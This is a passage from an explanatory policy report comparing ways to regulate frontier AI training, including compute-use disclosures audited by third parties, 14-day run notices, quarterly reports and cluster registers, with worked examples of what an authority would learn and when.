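3. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of the method, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't make its models more capable.
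4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might publish.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

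A developer that logs all its training can't avoid the duty by splitting a run, because each part appears in the log. So does further training of an existing model, whoever trained the original. Using rented or foreign computers makes no difference if the developer has to include all the compute it uses. The developer's plans don't matter either, because the log records work already done.

The difficulty is in sorting work by its purpose. Dean and Larsen count research as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety, but they concede that the category is hard to define precisely. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects most research to be a mixture and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. It proposes instead that companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with some exceptions, so that they would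 have no reason to use that compute to get ahead of competitors. Serving customers is also hard to separate from development, because a company can train on its customers' conversations, or ask an outside firm to generate data and send it back. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither.

A notification duty could avoid most of these arguments, because the authority mainly needs to know how large the biggest training jobs are. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and examine their purpose. A company could equally well list its ten largest training jobs and the weights each one started from.

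Without such a list, readers can learn little about any one run from the published shares. Suppose the company in the table has 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed. The 64,000 chips in its first category could perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations in two weeks, enough for two and a half runs like the example. Auditing doesn't solve this. Dean and Larsen think that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could equal the output of 6,000 chips, and the example needs only 4,000. But a run of 10^27 FLOP would be far too large to hide within an error of that size.

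This is the most burdensome of the designs. The company has to label every job, auditors need access to its systems, and the log has to leave out conversations with customers whose contracts don't let the company keep a record of them. As a side benefit, Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to check their own companies more carefully if a false disclosure could get them into legal trouble.

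### What the authority would know, and when

Suppose each duty applied to the developer in the running example, and it started its 87-day run on 1 February.

| Duty | When the authority first hears | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Notice 14 days before a run | 18 January | The size of this run |
| Compute accounts every two weeks | Mid-February | How much compute went to research |
| Quarterly report on past work | 15 April | What the company trained, 13 days before the run ends |
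| Register of clusters | When the owner registers, perhaps a year earlier | Who has enough chips for such a run |

On a cluster at the 2023 order's threshold, the run would finish by 4 February, before both the first accounts and the quarterly report. An authority that wants the chance to halt a particular run therefore still needs notice of it. If it only wants to follow where the technology is heading, it could do without notices, because regular reports from the largest companies would probably serve it better.

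The designs are more useful for checking whether a notice is missing. If the company with 100,000 chips devoted 64% of them to research for a quarter, it could have performed about 2 × 10^26 operations, 20 times the EU threshold. It might have used them all on small experiments, but an authority that had received no notice would know which company to question. A register would also help the authority identify companies to question that had never reported anything.

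A legislator can combine these approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider mixed triggers, such as regulating everything a company does once it has trained one model with 10^26 FLOP. A sensible combination would require the few largest developers to file a quarterly report listing the runs they expect in the next six months, as the 2024 American proposal did, and keep the 14-day notice for any run above the threshold, by any developer. The reports would cover the distilled models and research methods that a compute threshold misses. Smaller companies would still have to give notice of a $10 million run, even if their spending was too low for them to be covered otherwise.
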